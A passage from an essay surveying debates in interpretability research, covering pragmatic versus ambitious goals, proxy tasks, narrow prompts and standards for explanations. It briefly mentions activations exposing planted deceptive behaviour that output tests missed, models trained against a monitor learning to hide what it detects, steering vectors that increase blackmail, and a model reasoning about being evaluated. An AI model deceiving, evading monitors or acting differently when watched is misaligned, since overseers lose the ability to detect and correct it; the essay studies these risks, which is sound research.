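| Controlling behaviour | Prompting often works better than methods that change activations |
| Steering vectors | Cheap and effective, but often weaker on related tasks that differ from the examples used to make them |
| Editing facts | Early methods damaged other abilities, and newer ones do so much less |
| Detecting hidden behaviour | Activations revealed planted deceptive behaviour that ordinary tests missed |
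| Helping AI agents audit models | No clear gain from current tools that read activations |

The fourth row is the strongest argument for looking inside a model, because testing outputs alone had failed. But researchers had planted the behaviour, and a model that develops deception on its own might represent it differently.

Little of this depends on knowing a circuit. The survey includes circuit discovery among promising methods for monitoring models, but its example is a hypothetical system that stops a model from explaining how to make a bomb. Barez and colleagues also warn that partial explanations can create false confidence. Researchers who find no deception circuit among the 10% of connections with the highest attribution scores should report only that, and not conclude that the model has none.

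The survey rates six approaches to interpretability on several scales. It rates the pragmatic approach high on scalability and medium on robustness to deception, and the ambitious approach, which seeks a complete explanation, low on scalability and high on robustness. The high robustness rating seems to describe what a complete explanation would offer. Existing circuits leave out too much to justify it.

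### Research without a known use

One commenter on the Google DeepMind team's post objected that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. A researcher who considers only plans that should produce results within ten years would probably never attempt such work. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental steps. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to pursue it. But it thinks researchers already do more of it than its value justifies, because they enjoy it.

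Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, so their example doesn't show how often undirected research produces useful results. Newton's theory also made exact predictions about planetary motion long before most of its practical uses were found. Their example is therefore a good argument against requiring a practical goal in advance, but not against requiring that a theory be tested.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) argues that complete understanding remains worth pursuing. Gao compares current methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a small clue, and the clues may mislead. A debugger shows the program's internal state, which makes false assumptions quick to find. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from today's models, and argues that people who understand why a safety method works are more likely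 to know when it will stop working.

The comparison assumes that the tool shows the true state of the system. Explanations of neural networks don't yet do this reliably; the Mary-and-John circuit, for example, scored low under stricter tests. Gao accepts that the field is far from its goal. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they use weaker tests and try to make them stricter over time.

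Gao cites OpenAI's work on models trained with sparse weights as evidence of progress. The heads of the Mary-and-John circuit have 1,664 channels in total, while about half a dozen channels and neurons in the sparse models can explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. The test is also somewhat stricter, because it replaces everything else with averages over all the training data instead of over prompts for the same task. But the sparse models were built to be easy to interpret, and Gao's suggestion that the method could extend to existing models is still a guess.

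A commenter objected that nobody could fully understand a large model because it contains too much detail for one person to hold in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes the answer. Another commenter defended the ambitious approach, arguing that training a model to pass a simpler monitor may teach it to hide what the monitor is meant to detect. A deeper explanation might instead help developers find and correct the cause.

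Some organisations continue to pursue ambitious interpretability goals. In *Returning to ARC*, the executive director of the Alignment Research Center describes its plan to find mechanistic explanations of neural networks and use them to detect and correct misalignment.

### Does a better score mean better understanding?

Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) that the pragmatic approach mixes two standards for judging research, whether researchers learned how a model works and whether a chosen score improved. Yogesh expects the second to crowd out the first because a better score is easier to show. Interpretability also takes more resources than black-box methods, yet has to beat them on the same task. The projects that survive will then be those that raise scores, whatever they reveal about the model.

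Yogesh's example is natural language autoencoders, for which Anthropic trains Claude to translate its activations into text. The text is easy to read, but no one can tell which part of an activation produced which part of it. Anthropic acknowledges that the translator may infer things the activation doesn't contain. A report that the model was "reasoning about being evaluated" could therefore describe something that wasn't in the activation.

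The example shows that a tool can look useful without explaining a model, but it isn't evidence that proxy tasks stopped anyone from seeking an explanation. Under Google DeepMind's rules, a successful prediction about a mechanism also counts as a proxy task, so a project can pass without beating a black-box method. Yogesh's concern applies more to how people use the rules than to the rules themselves. A team with two weeks to show a result will probably find it easier to improve a score than to explain a mechanism.

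*Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety*, a proposal at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tries to combine the two aims. It draws on the political scientist Donald Stokes, who classified research by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and, separately, whether it has a practical use in view. Niels Bohr studied the atom only to understand it, and Thomas Edison invented only for practical use. Louis Pasteur did both, since his work on why wine and milk spoil led to a better understanding of microbes. Stokes called work like Pasteur's use-inspired basic research.

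In interpretability, this would mean starting from a practical problem and trying to understand it well enough to know where a solution will fail. One example would be studying why some steering vectors make Sonnet 4.5 misbehave and others don't. The proposal's analogy with the economics of innovation makes it plausible that such work is productive, but doesn't show how much of the field should do it. Stokes's scheme also leaves room for research like Bohr's. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, another response to the debate, likewise holds that the pragmatic and ambitious sides each get something right and miss something.

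### Narrow prompts and the full range of text

Researchers also disagree about which prompts to study. After Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing, Chris Olah told its researchers that he worried about explanations that hold only for a narrow set of prompts. In Anthropic's early days, he had studied arithmetic in language models by prompting them only with arithmetic expressions. He quickly found interesting patterns and began to form a partial explanation. When he returned to the full range of training text, the explanation no longer held, because the components he thought he understood were also doing other things, which were often their main function.

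Olah called this a casual investigation, much less rigorous than causal scrubbing. He was troubled that his explanation had been misleading, which he considered far worse than being incomplete. His main aim is to know whether a model will be safe in unfamiliar situations, and an explanation tied to familiar prompts may fail in those situations.

Buck Shlegeris, then at Redwood, replied that the standard account of induction heads has the same weakness, because it describes what those heads do on text with repetitions and they also do other things. He added that such text is a far larger category than sentences of the Mary-and-John type. Based on many random examples, Olah thought that most induction heads mainly perform induction, though he hadn't studied this rigorously.

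The two also disagree about how far anyone can understand a model without its data. Shlegeris thinks a model's internals are so closely tied to the data that researchers should accept this dependence. Olah agrees that data helps, just as it helps to watch an unfamiliar program run, but he would rather start with a general description and then apply it to particular data. In his protein analogy, researchers with a table of binding affinities can work out what happens in any mixture, but they can't get the table by observing one mixture.

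Another Redwood researcher partly agreed with Olah. After skimming at least 10,000 passages of web text, he thought the exact Mary-and-John task was not central to what a language model does. He wasn't sure studying it in GPT-2 was much better than studying it in a small model trained only on that task. Olah said he might even prefer the small model. In a real language model, overlapping circuits can stay hidden on narrow prompts and become active on others. This is less likely in a model trained on one task, although researchers may also learn less about real models from it.

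The later study of copy suppression supports both sides to some extent. The narrow Mary-and-John study drew attention to the negative name mover head but missed its general role.

### What the sides agree on

All the positions allow for explanations that make falsifiable predictions. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an older critique, objected that interpretability mostly explains phenomena after someone else has found them. This objection holds for the sudden improvement during training, which ordinary tests of copying would have revealed without anyone looking for induction heads. But the mechanism also led to the correct prediction that one-layer models would develop in-context learning if their keys included the previous token.

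The pragmatic side wants explanations to predict behaviour where possible. Google DeepMind's team considers it better evidence to show that a vector increases blackmail than to show that a feature with a suitable label has some causal effect. The ambitious side also values internal tests, such as replacing activations with the values an explanation implies and checking whether the model still works. Both kinds of test can refute an explanation, but only predicting behaviour shows directly that the explanation is useful.

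Simple baselines are more controversial. If someone wants to deploy a method, the extra work of looking inside the model is a reason to compare it with simpler alternatives such as prompting, contrary to Yogesh's complaint. An account of how attention heads produce an answer needs to be compared with a rival account or a random set of heads, because prompting doesn't explain how the model produces the answer.

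Olah and the supporters of use-inspired research both want researchers to state where an explanation applies. Reuse by others is a weaker criterion because it shows only that a result is convenient or helpful. Many people use the logit lens even though it fails badly on some models, while few have adopted causal scrubbing. Google DeepMind's team also values datasets and software that help others make progress.

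Reporting failures matters because, as Leo Gao points out, researchers have little incentive to use stricter tests, which make their results look less impressive. Smith and colleagues published their negative results as informal notes because they didn't consider them suitable for a paper. Without such reports, other teams might have spent months on the same idea.

Some work on circuits does well by these criteria, though none meets them all. Wang and colleagues reported their circuit's worst completeness score, and many others have reused the circuit, but it covers only 15 templates. Gao and Gao set a numerical limit in advance for their attention formula and reported that the formula failed, but they studied only short prompts with two labels. Gross and colleagues' proofs cover every possible input, but only for models that find the largest of four numbers.
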